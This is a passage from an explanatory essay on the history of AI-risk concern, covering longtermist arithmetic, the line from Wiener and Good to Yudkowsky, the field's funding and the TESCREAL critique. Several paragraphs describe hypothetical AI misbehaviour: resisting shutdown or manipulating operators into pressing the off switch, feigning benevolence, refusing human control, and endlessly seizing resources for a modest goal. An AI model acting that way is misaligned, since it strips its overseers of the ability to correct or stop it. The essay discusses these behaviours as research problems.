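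One reader found a stranger consequence of the simplest model. In a note, Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the fraction of people the launch is expected to kill. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 percent of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so the launch passes the test. Yet almost everyone would regard it as mass murder for the benefit of a few. Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that a 97 percent risk was acceptable, only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the numbers are the same.

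The two launches are equal on Bostrom's model, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity continuing should think the gamble with extinction is worse. The 3 percent who survive one launch could have children and rebuild, whereas the other, with its 97 percent chance of extinction, would probably leave nobody.

His timing results are sensitive in the same way. Suppose, as another reader suggested, that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the earlier example, with a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19 to about 6 percent. Many parents who aren't longtermists would presumably make that sacrifice.

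Critics also complained that Bostrom gave too little attention to other ways of living longer, such as medical research that doesn't require a superintelligence. He agreed that progress there would justify a longer wait. In the paper he estimates that if age-related decline were about to fall by 90 percent, waiting fifty years would harm people less than waiting ten years does now. But he thought such research had been slow so far.

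### What governments should pay

Carl Shulman, who helped write the Singularity Institute's 2010 statement, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024) that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations don't matter at all. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute issued the essay as a working paper, and it was due to appear in the collection *Essays on Longtermism*.

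One argument that leaves out future generations relies on cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its price. An agency first works out how much people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation uses a range that starts at $7 million, with a main figure of $11.8 million.

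Shulman and Thornley take their risks largely from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He estimates a 10 percent existential risk from AI over the next century, a 3 percent existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give at least a 17 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or about 1.85 percent per decade. The average American would therefore have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

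They propose a ten-year programme that they expect to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. The benefit to the United States is:

- 0.055 percent × 330 million people = 181,500 lives
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
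- $1.27 trillion, discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years = $646 billion

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so their share of the benefits is worth $517 billion, still more than the programme costs. Shulman and Thornley actually expect the programme to lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that estimate, a 3 percent discount rate and the $11.8 million figure, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

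The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which they base on judgment rather than data. On their most cautious figures, if the programme lowered the risk by less than about 0.077 points, the benefits to living Americans alone wouldn't cover its cost. They also admit that the estimates for AI are the most speculative. They can justify the pandemic measures by the damage that another COVID-19 would do, but there is no comparable AI disaster on record.

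AI is also a small part of the programme. Most of the money would go on vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring for new germs, and at most $10 billion would go on AI safety research and governance. The programme as a whole could therefore pass the test even if the AI spending were useless. On its own, the AI spending would be justified if it lowered the risk of catastrophe this decade by only about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord's estimate implies an AI risk of about 1 percent per decade, so the spending would have to remove roughly 1/700 of that risk. If the true risk were a hundredth of Ord's estimate, it would have to remove about a seventh, which is a lot to expect from $10 billion.

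Shulman and Thornley think the argument from future lives "overshoots" as a guide for governments. If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, a measure that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 100,000 lives in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million, a government should be willing to pay $700 billion for it. Under the ordinary test, which counts only living Americans, the same measure is worth about $2.3 million. A government that followed the first calculation might cut pensions and medical care to build underground refuges, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley argue that the ordinary test would reduce existential risk by almost as much and that voters could accept it. They think governments should spend on refuges only as much as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future.

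Ord replied online that the argument does not overshoot. He said many moral views treat it as especially bad for one generation to end humanity, for reasons that can concern the past as well as the future, and that these views justify much extra effort. The reply in defence of the essay was that cost-benefit analysis sets how much governments should spend, and that people could still use longtermist reasons to persuade governments to spend it.

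Shulman and Thornley's AI measures are research, norms and policies, and they don't require anyone to wait decades for better medicine. They even count very cautious regulation among the burdens of a longtermist policy, because people might miss out on cures. Someone who cares only about people now alive can therefore support their programme and still agree with Bostrom that a fifty-year ban would sacrifice too much. On Bostrom's assumptions, such a ban would deprive 8 billion people of nearly 1,000 years each. But if we also count 100 trillion future people who might each live for a century, lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would justify that loss.

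## Did the early warnings shape the modern field, or were they rediscovered?

Yudkowsky and colleagues began the Singularity Institute's 2010 statement with I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, so at least one early text had reached the people who built the modern field.

A citation, however, shows only that the author knew of the earlier work by the time of writing, not that the idea came from it. People also think of something themselves and then look for a distinguished predecessor. Borrowed wording and a writer's own account of what changed their mind are better evidence of influence.

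### From Good to the Singularity Institute

Good's 1965 paper had at least one attentive reader within ten years. In "The Ignorance Explosion" (1974), Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that the survival of man "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which is Good's opening sentence with "may" added. Luke Muehlhauser quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, his 2012 timeline of early ideas. Lukasiewicz added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant. Good did not express a similar doubt about the sentence until 1998.

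Good may have had a predecessor in the mathematician John von Neumann, who lectured at the University of Illinois in December 1949 on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann said that this process degenerates below a critical size but can become "explosive" above it, with each machine producing others more complex than itself. Good used the word "explosion" in 1959 and might have got it from von Neumann, but two mathematicians writing soon after the atomic bomb could easily have chosen the same metaphor independently.

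Vernor Vinge knew of both von Neumann and Good. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) repeated an account of a conversation in which von Neumann spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann meant only ordinary progress. Vinge also quoted Good's definition and argument, including the condition that the machine be docile, but left out the sentence about survival.

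According to Vinge, science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the impact of the idea. Those who tried to work out what technology would do found that they could no longer imagine the future beyond a certain point, and that this point kept getting closer. Good's ideas may therefore have reached the 1990s partly through fiction, which rarely includes references.

Yudkowsky (1998) described the next link himself in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message he posted online that September. He had borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from the library and read on page 47 that human history would reach "a kind of singularity", after which the world would pass beyond our understanding. He first thought that Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

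Vinge clearly changed the course of Yudkowsky's life but doesn't seem to have frightened him. Yudkowsky at first felt sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, and took this to mean that he would survive and become one of them. By the time he posted the message, he thought that such minds might be ethical and still take people apart "for spare atoms". But he wrote that his dedication was much the same whether he put the probabilities of the outcomes he feared at 0 or 90 percent, and he asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater".

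Good was enthusiastic in 1962, Vinge was alarmed in 1993, and Yudkowsky was enthusiastic in 1998, when he sounded much more like Hans Moravec than like Edward Fredkin. The forecast passed from one man to the next, but the warning did not always pass with it, so the line from Good to Yudkowsky is weaker evidence that the early warnings shaped the field.

His institute began in the same spirit. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, write that it first set out to build safe advanced AI because of the enormous good such a system could do. It later turned to the dangers, though they can't say exactly when. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, gives a partial answer from the institute's tax forms. The forms gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until 2006, and the wording changed in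 2007.

The reference list of the 2010 statement shows how little the institute then drew on early writers. Only five of its 26 works date from before 2000. Two are Good's paper and Vinge's. The other three are a book of moral philosophy, an unpublished manuscript by the economist Robin Hanson, and the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which Yudkowsky and colleagues mention as an infamous underestimate of how hard AI would be. Wiener, Turing and Fredkin don't appear, and Marvin Minsky appears only as a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal.

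A short introduction needn't cite everyone, but the references show that the institute took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good. The statement's argument that a superintelligent machine would take the resources people need relies instead on papers that Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom wrote between 2004 and 2008. Omohundro had presented one of them at the institute's own conference.

The blog post *Go read some Vernor Vinge* goes further, claiming that Vinge's essays of 1983 and 1993 contain basically all the concepts people argue about today. That is too generous, because the 1993 essay has a good deal on speed, competition and confinement but little on how people might give a machine the wrong purpose, which was Wiener's main worry and later the institute's.

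Some of the missing links may lie in conversations that the public can't read. The Extropians mailing list, which transhumanists started in 1991, held hundreds of discussions of ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Muehlhauser wrote that the subscribers had agreed to keep everything from before 1998 private. A reader then found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the public archive, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. That still leaves about five years of private posts in which somebody could have shared Wiener's article or first multiplied the risk by trillions of future lives.

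### Wiener and Stuart Russell

Wiener is also missing from Muehlhauser's timeline, which is more surprising because its purpose was to find early arguments about dangerous machines. This may be because Muehlhauser included an idea only where he thought it was new, and he credited the idea of machines that follow instructions too literally to Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947). The robots in the story must "guard men from harm", so they interfere with every part of life and lobotomise people who resist.

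But Muehlhauser also lists later works on the same theme under that entry, including some by Isaac Asimov, Minsky and Yudkowsky, and Wiener's 1960 article isn't among them. Probably neither Muehlhauser nor his research assistants knew it.

The following year, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, Jonah Sinick noted the article's similarity to Yudkowsky's thinking. This would have been an odd thing to point out if Yudkowsky's readers had already considered Wiener one of his sources. Even in 2020, the LessWrong user who posted *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks* thought the pioneers had hardly cared about the risks.

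Wiener's clearest heir is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. In 2016 Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe described the risk as deploying "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives". They said Wiener had stated this problem clearly in 1960 and that "we still have not solved it". Russell wrote a book about the choice of a machine's purpose, *Human Compatible* (2019), and co-wrote *TASRA*, the 2023 classification of risks that credits Wiener.

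Russell and Dafoe's sentence combines Wiener's idea with Good's. Wiener thought a machine could do irreversible damage just by being fast, and Good contributed the idea of a machine that outthinks its makers. Most later accounts of the problem also combine the two.

Russell plainly regards himself as continuing Wiener's argument, but he may not have learned to worry from Wiener. The 2016 article appeared two years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had brought the subject wide attention. Russell could have become worried for other reasons and then found that Wiener had put the concern best. Russell's textbook doesn't settle the matter either. The Singularity Institute cited the third edition in 2010, but only as evidence that algorithms were getting better.

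Other AI researchers reacted as if they were hearing something new. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by someone who spent twelve years arguing about AI risk, recalls that when Russell began to speak out, most of them "just did not want to hear about it". Deep learning researchers had been the underdogs, and their methods had only just begun to work. Andrew Ng compared concern about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yoshua Bengio, a leader in deep learning, went from dismissing the concern as nonsense to thinking a few people should look into it.

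Fredkin's colleagues had been no more willing to listen in the 1970s. If the profession had remembered Wiener, Fredkin and Minsky, it might still have rejected Russell's argument, but it would have had older, and perhaps better, answers ready.

### Arriving separately

Several later writers apparently rediscovered the warning on their own. Richard Posner, an American legal scholar, discussed the risks of AI at some length in *Catastrophe* (2004). In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, wrote on its blog that his analysis appeared to be "intellectually independent from the Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition". Posner feared that machines would become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to be "bossed around by a dumber species". Such machines resemble Wiener's clever slave more than Bostrom's paperclip machine, which never reconsiders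 its goal.

In 1987 the journalist Mitchell Waldrop, inspired by Asimov's laws of robotics, called for a "theory and practice of machine ethics". He reasoned that machines would embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers meant them to.

C. Maxwell Cade reached a similar worry through a political argument in a 1966 book about other worlds. He argued that a government would get worse advice if it kept information from its machine, but would hand over control of the country if it kept nothing back. He expected rival states to feel forced to hand over control, which would leave the whole Earth under one machine dictatorship. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, published the same year, an American and a Soviet supercomputer link up and become steadily more powerful. Good had looked forward to such a link four years earlier.

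Even if these writers didn't influence one another, they shared a popular culture. Wiener and Minsky both used "The Monkey's Paw", Waldrop named Asimov, and Vinge's contemporaries in science fiction all read each other's work. The number of separate warnings makes it more likely that somebody would have raised the alarm even without Bostrom or Yudkowsky. It is weaker evidence that the alarm is justified, since people who grow up on the same stories can make the same mistake.

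The rediscovery seems to have been thorough. Muehlhauser had hoped that the old literature might contain a good idea he hadn't met before, but he reported that "This did not turn out to be the case". By 2012 he already knew every good idea he found there, though his own institute's statement had cited so few of the early authors. Either the ideas had passed from person to person without their authors' names, or they are fairly easy to think of once one takes intelligent machines seriously.

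The modern field also took some of these problems further. For example, the wrong purpose can be dangerous even if we take the obvious precaution of making it modest. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only task is to make a million paperclips and then shut down, an example that Burden and colleagues retell. Suppose that after making and counting the paperclips, the machine is 99.99 percent sure that there are a million. Another count would raise that to 99.999 percent, and since nothing else it could do would improve its score, it counts again. Eventually it has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

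Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist the off switch. Nate Soares and colleagues then asked whether one could solve this by giving the machine credit for being switched off. Suppose that it expects a score of 60 from carrying on with its task:

- If shutdown scores 20, the machine loses 40 by allowing it, so it resists.
- If shutdown scores 90, the machine gains 30, so it tries to make people press the button.
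- If the scores are equal, the machine has nothing to lose from shutdown. It can take large risks with its task and get people to switch it off whenever a gamble fails.

None of the three is what the operator wants.

Yudkowsky also proposed an answer to a difficulty Minsky had raised in 1984, that people don't really know what they want. Under his proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, the machine would act on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agreed. He left open how much agreement the machine would need. Muehlhauser lists both men under the same heading but doesn't say whether one had read the other.

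### The founders and effective altruism

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, more than eleven years before anyone chose the name "effective altruism". Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's professional society, held a symposium on machine ethics that autumn, and ran a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008 and 2009. Of the events people usually count as milestones, only the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico came after the movement had its name.

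The two oldest organisations came out of transhumanism. Many transhumanists hoped to live long enough to see the distant future, so they had a more personal interest in it than most longtermists do. The connection to transhumanism didn't help the organisations' reputation. In *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees put Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. In 2023 Rees co-edited the book that contains the history of AI safety by Burden and colleagues.

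We can conclude less from these dates about longtermism than about effective altruism. Bostrom had already argued from the vast number of future lives in *Astronomical Waste*, published two years before he founded his institute. Yudkowsky's 1998 message contains no such argument. If anything, he was then impatient with people who wanted to delay the singularity.

*AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a memoir by a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, describes how the two communities met. In 2008 the writer tried to contact Yudkowsky while "trying to figure out the optimal way to use my life", and later met someone in the San Francisco Bay Area who argued that AI risk should come before climate change. In 2009 the writer went to stay with the people worried about AI and counted about twenty of them in the South Bay, though many more commented on their blogs.

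In 2013 the writer went to a weekend organised by the Centre for Effective Altruism, where speakers debated whether global poverty, animal welfare or extinction risk was the best cause. More of the audience moved towards extinction risk than away from it. So two years after the movement got its name, people who had supported that cause for years were still persuading its members to take it up. As late as 2018, Garfinkel's *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* described work on AI risk as a "still fairly small portion" of what effective altruists did.

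The concern therefore didn't originate in effective altruism, and its earliest versions didn't originate in longtermism. But the 2008 conversations complicate this a little, because comparing AI with climate change to find the best possible use of a life is effective altruist reasoning, three years before the movement had its name. That way of ranking causes was present in the small community that revived the concern, though Wiener and Good hadn't relied on it.

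### Who paid

Peter Thiel, an investor, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, were the main funders of the early organisations. Thiel seems to have last donated in the area in 2015. The next year Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, and its money soon expanded the work. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million and OpenAI $30 million. OpenAI now builds some of the systems that safety researchers worry about, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the larger grant counts as spending on safety.

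The Next Web reports that Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) had founders and early staff sympathetic to effective altruism, and that this put it years ahead of others on AI safety. According to a funding overview quoted by Longterm Wiki, it was "probably the largest funder of AI safety in the world" in 2023.

More recent figures are harder to compare. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a total for all causes, from malaria to AI. The post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates how the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's money, divided its grants among 89 organisations, but its author sorted them after a brief look at their websites. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* collects what other funders have announced, including Longview, which advises large donors, but some of those totals may include other causes.

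| Funder | Year | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2019 | $55 million over five years | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2021 | $15–20 million | All causes, much of it AI safety | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| Open Philanthropy | 2023 | About $46 million | AI safety | Longterm Wiki |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | About $29 million | AI, at 86 percent of $34 million | *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* |
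| Longview | 2025 | Over $60 million | Grants it directed | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | Over $1 billion | All causes | Coefficient Giving |

Funding has kept growing in 2026. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. At that rate, Longview will direct about $354 million in 2026, nearly six times as much as the year before. Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million.

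Around 2021, Greaves and MacAskill estimated that Open Philanthropy spent under $30 million a year on AI. If Tallinn gave the same 86 percent of his donations to AI that his fund gave in 2025, he contributed between $13 million and $17 million. By this rough calculation, Open Philanthropy provided at most about 70 percent of their combined spending on AI. That is a large share for one donor, but the field would have survived without it.

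The institutions owed something to longtermist reasoning, and not just to rich people who happened to be effective altruists. 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* introduces the case for AI work as one about having a lasting effect on the long-term future, and says that this case had moved millions of dollars and led many people to change careers. Garfinkel, who worked on these questions, wanted much better analysis of the arguments before he would feel comfortable telling people to switch careers.

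How much the field owed to effective altruism depends on what would have happened without it. The Singularity Institute existed for more than a decade without the movement, but in 2009 only about twenty people around it were worried about AI. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in 2016, the year Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus. Governments took up the subject in earnest only in 2023, after ChatGPT, when Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. Without the movement's funding, they would presumably still have reacted to ChatGPT, but would have found far fewer researchers to hire.

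## How do defenders and critics read this history today?

Defenders of work on AI risk say the concern is older than effective altruism and longtermism, and that anyone a machine might kill has reason to share it. Critics say a few related ideologies, including longtermism, produced today's version of the concern and are the reason it gets so much money and attention.

### "You and everyone you know"

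The blogger Scott Alexander gave the best-known short defence in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, objected to how effective altruists were introducing people to AI risk. They would begin by asking whether a descendant in the year 30,000 matters as much as you do. He thought it better to say that if you are under about 50, "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". (Unaligned AI has goals that people don't want it to have.)

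He cited a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. These are forecasts of when AI will transform the world, not of how likely it is to kill anyone. If it has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2052 and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone when it does, the risk of dying that way by then is 5 percent, which is still high enough to worry about.

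Alexander thought that longtermism could lead to different conclusions from ordinary concern for the next hundred years but rarely does in practice. As an example of a difference, he compared lifting 1 billion people out of poverty for certain with preventing a nuclear war that had a 1 percent chance of killing 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who ignores future generations might be indifferent, while a longtermist would much rather prevent the war. But he admitted that nobody is ever offered the first option.

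His figures for donations are more useful. Lowering the chance of an apocalypse by one in a million is worth about 7,000 lives. Alexander thought a donor could save that many for $30 million through the best global health charities, so spending on AI safety does more good if $30 million lowers the risk by more than one in a million, even when future generations are left out. He thought it probably could. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures imply that a one-in-a-million reduction would cost $100 million, so, as in the earlier comparison with bednets, whether AI safety is the better use of the money depends on how large the risk is.

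Alexander was also writing about donations, which don't delay AI development. A long halt could deprive people alive today of cures that AI might bring, so the two moral views can lead to very different conclusions about a halt, as Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing shows.

In a long reply below Alexander's essay, William MacAskill agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes "even if everyone only cared about the next 20 years". But he preferred to promote the goal he believed in, protecting future generations, because people who had learned only to fear extinction might later pursue other aims. They might decide that AI could make them immortal, judge the risk small by comparison, and want AI sooner. If progress in AI slowed, they might lose interest. They would also have less reason to care about a future in which people control AI but use it to lock in bad values.

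MacAskill also doubted that fear of AI is persuasive. In message testing by the research group Rethink Priorities, one of the most successful messages warned about threats that "your children or grandchildren" would face. When the group asked how much governments should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last. But the group hadn't tested Alexander's message, and people's opinions about AI may have changed since ChatGPT came out.

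A commenter answered MacAskill that nobody will work on AI risk without first accepting the arguments about AI, and that someone who accepts them hardly needs longtermism. This is a good reply if the aim is to recruit AI researchers, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's worry about what those researchers will do if the danger starts to look smaller or further off. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* sides with Alexander, arguing that reducing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

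Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the danger to people now alive in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A reader who believes the title and wants to live needs no further moral premise to take the danger seriously. According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they argue that OpenAI and other companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. The reviewer thought the only question that matters about such a book is whether it is correct.

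Some critics question Yudkowsky's record. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* notes that he once expected his institute to build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010". This is a good reason to distrust his dates but a weaker objection to the book's main claim, which is about what will happen if somebody builds such a machine, whenever that happens.

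In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply on behalf of Mechanize, an AI company, to critics who say its work will destroy the world. They call these critics' claims unfalsifiable, meaning that nothing we could observe would count against them. Yudkowsky and his colleagues invited this charge in 2010, when they wrote that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent. If they treat a machine's bad behaviour as evidence of danger, they have to treat good behaviour as at least slight evidence of safety.

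Barnett and colleagues also complain that people worried about AI have a central figure, Yudkowsky, but no standard argument that critics could answer. If so, refuting the book would not refute other arguments, including Wiener's, which doesn't require a machine smarter than people.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Critics had been tying concern about AI to longtermism for several years by the time this book came out. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) explained the views of Jaan Tallinn, an early funder of the field, through longtermism, which it traced to Bostrom. Crary (2023) named AI as one of the two existential risks that longtermists consider most probable. An AFP report in the Taipei Times (2023) said that longtermism had "helped to frame" the debate about AI around extinction, and that critics thought this distracted people from data theft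 and biased algorithms.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who used to be a longtermist, have made the most ambitious version of this criticism. In a 2024 paper, they asked why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work people can. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, gives their answer, which is that much of the motivation is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children.

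TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements. Torres and Gebru discuss them in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to enhance human beings radically |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, from the 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | Transhumanism with an emphasis on the intelligence explosion |
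| Cosmism | Settle space and eventually re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | Learn to reason as well as possible |
| Effective altruism | Use evidence and reasoning to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Give priority to improving the long-run future |

Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and thinks longtermism ties its themes together. The acronym began as a way to save space. When Torres and Gebru mentioned Bostrom, for example, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, was close to a leading Cosmist, had ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped found longtermism.

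*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes a paper by Gebru and Torres that uses three kinds of evidence: the writings of people who want to build AGI, investigative reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Gebru and Torres conclude that the seven TESCREAL movements descend from early eugenics through transhumanism, and that many people belong to several of them. The movements expect either paradise or apocalypse, and discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ are common in them. Their supporters include very rich people such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel.

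Some critics see the AI utopia and the AI apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin". They argue that companies can call themselves safety organisations protecting humanity's future while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products already do.

This evidence shows that many of the people involved knew each other and imagined a similar future. It is weaker evidence of why companies want AGI, because a machine that could do any job would be extremely valuable, and investors could want it for that reason without being transhumanists. Gebru and Torres themselves say that not everyone who wants to build AGI shares these views.

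The thesis also doesn't easily explain why anyone is afraid of AI. According to Torres, accelerationists, who want to build AGI quickly, and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky have much the same vision of utopia and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. If so, the vision can't be what frightens the doomers, because the accelerationists share it. Yudkowsky already had it in the 1990s, when he was impatient for the singularity, and Torres thinks he became more anxious in the early 2000s. His opinion of what a superhuman machine would do seems to have changed, rather than his vision of utopia.

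Gebru has some evidence that longtermist reasoning was at work. She recalls that, more than ten years earlier, someone told her about a speech Thiel had given at an effective altruism conference. This person said that even a tiny chance of a superintelligence wiping us out should take priority, "because there will be so many people in the future". Her account is second-hand, but Bostrom published arguments of the same form.

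Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replies that no significant number of people have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion risk. In Brennan's experience, people who worry about AI expect it soon, generally well before 2100. Neither Gebru nor Brennan offers a count, so we don't know how many people were persuaded by tiny probabilities and how many thought the risk was large.

Brennan grants that the acronym is useful for pointing out assumptions that opponents share. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting, though the two parties think they agree on very little. But Brennan thinks Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

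James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who favour a left-wing futurism, are less generous in their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025) links to the essay.

### Forums, forecasts and fellowships

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues make a more modest claim that is easier to support. They study how the field works now and describe it as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examine its online forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions.

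Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*. The student follows the debates on the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends free time reading safety papers posted on the same forums. They also point to the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried backed in 2022. Its grants helped the community grow, and the community survived when his exchange went bankrupt later that year.

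They call ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk "foundational" to this field, and date its community to the early 2000s. This is consistent with Wiener's having worried in 1960, because he didn't found the community's forums. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* likewise says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths.

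The study appeared in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday* as the TESCREAL paper. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's introduction, which argues that the power and wealth of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. So critics and defenders of the field both complain that wealthy people set the agenda.

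The following year, AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that campaigns on the effects of algorithms, published the position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously and agree that future people matter, but they object to how longtermists and effective altruists reason about AI.

Loi and colleagues first object to determinism. They argue that when people assume superintelligence is coming anyway, they discuss how to align it instead of whether anyone should build it. Their evidence includes a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that his company knows how to build AGI. This is a fair criticism of Altman, and of Good and Vinge too. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky, whose 2023 essay, which Loi and colleagues cite in a note, called for AI development to be shut down.

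Their second complaint is that the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from asking experts for their opinions, whereas we can learn the probability of heads by tossing a coin many times. Longtermists multiply this opinion by an almost infinite number of future people, and the result outweighs everything else. The objection to relying on opinion applies equally to Alexander, since nobody has observed how often superintelligence kills everyone. But he counts only people now alive, so the objection to multiplying by future people doesn't apply to him, and someone who reasons as he does can still weigh the danger against poverty or discrimination.

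Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists also neglect dangers with complicated causes. In their example, human rights violations weaken a democracy, the weakened democracy fails to cooperate with others, and people are then unable to deal with existential threats. If each of the three steps had a 30 percent chance of following from the one before, the full chain would have a 2.7 percent chance of occurring, higher than some estimates of the risk from AI. They concede that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

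As evidence of political influence, critics cite a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy that placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the funder had access to an important office, but not whether Heinrich would have acted differently without the fellow.

They also argue that existential risk is a convenient worry for companies, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. This may explain why a company would be happy to fund safety research. But a company that accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion would have to stop building its main product.

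### Where Wiener fits

The history that critics trace doesn't include Wiener. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s and finds its roots in eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. Globaia's guide to the 2024 paper dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. Wiener had no connection with any of this. His warnings concerned workers, generals and factory owners, and he didn't look forward to a posthuman future.

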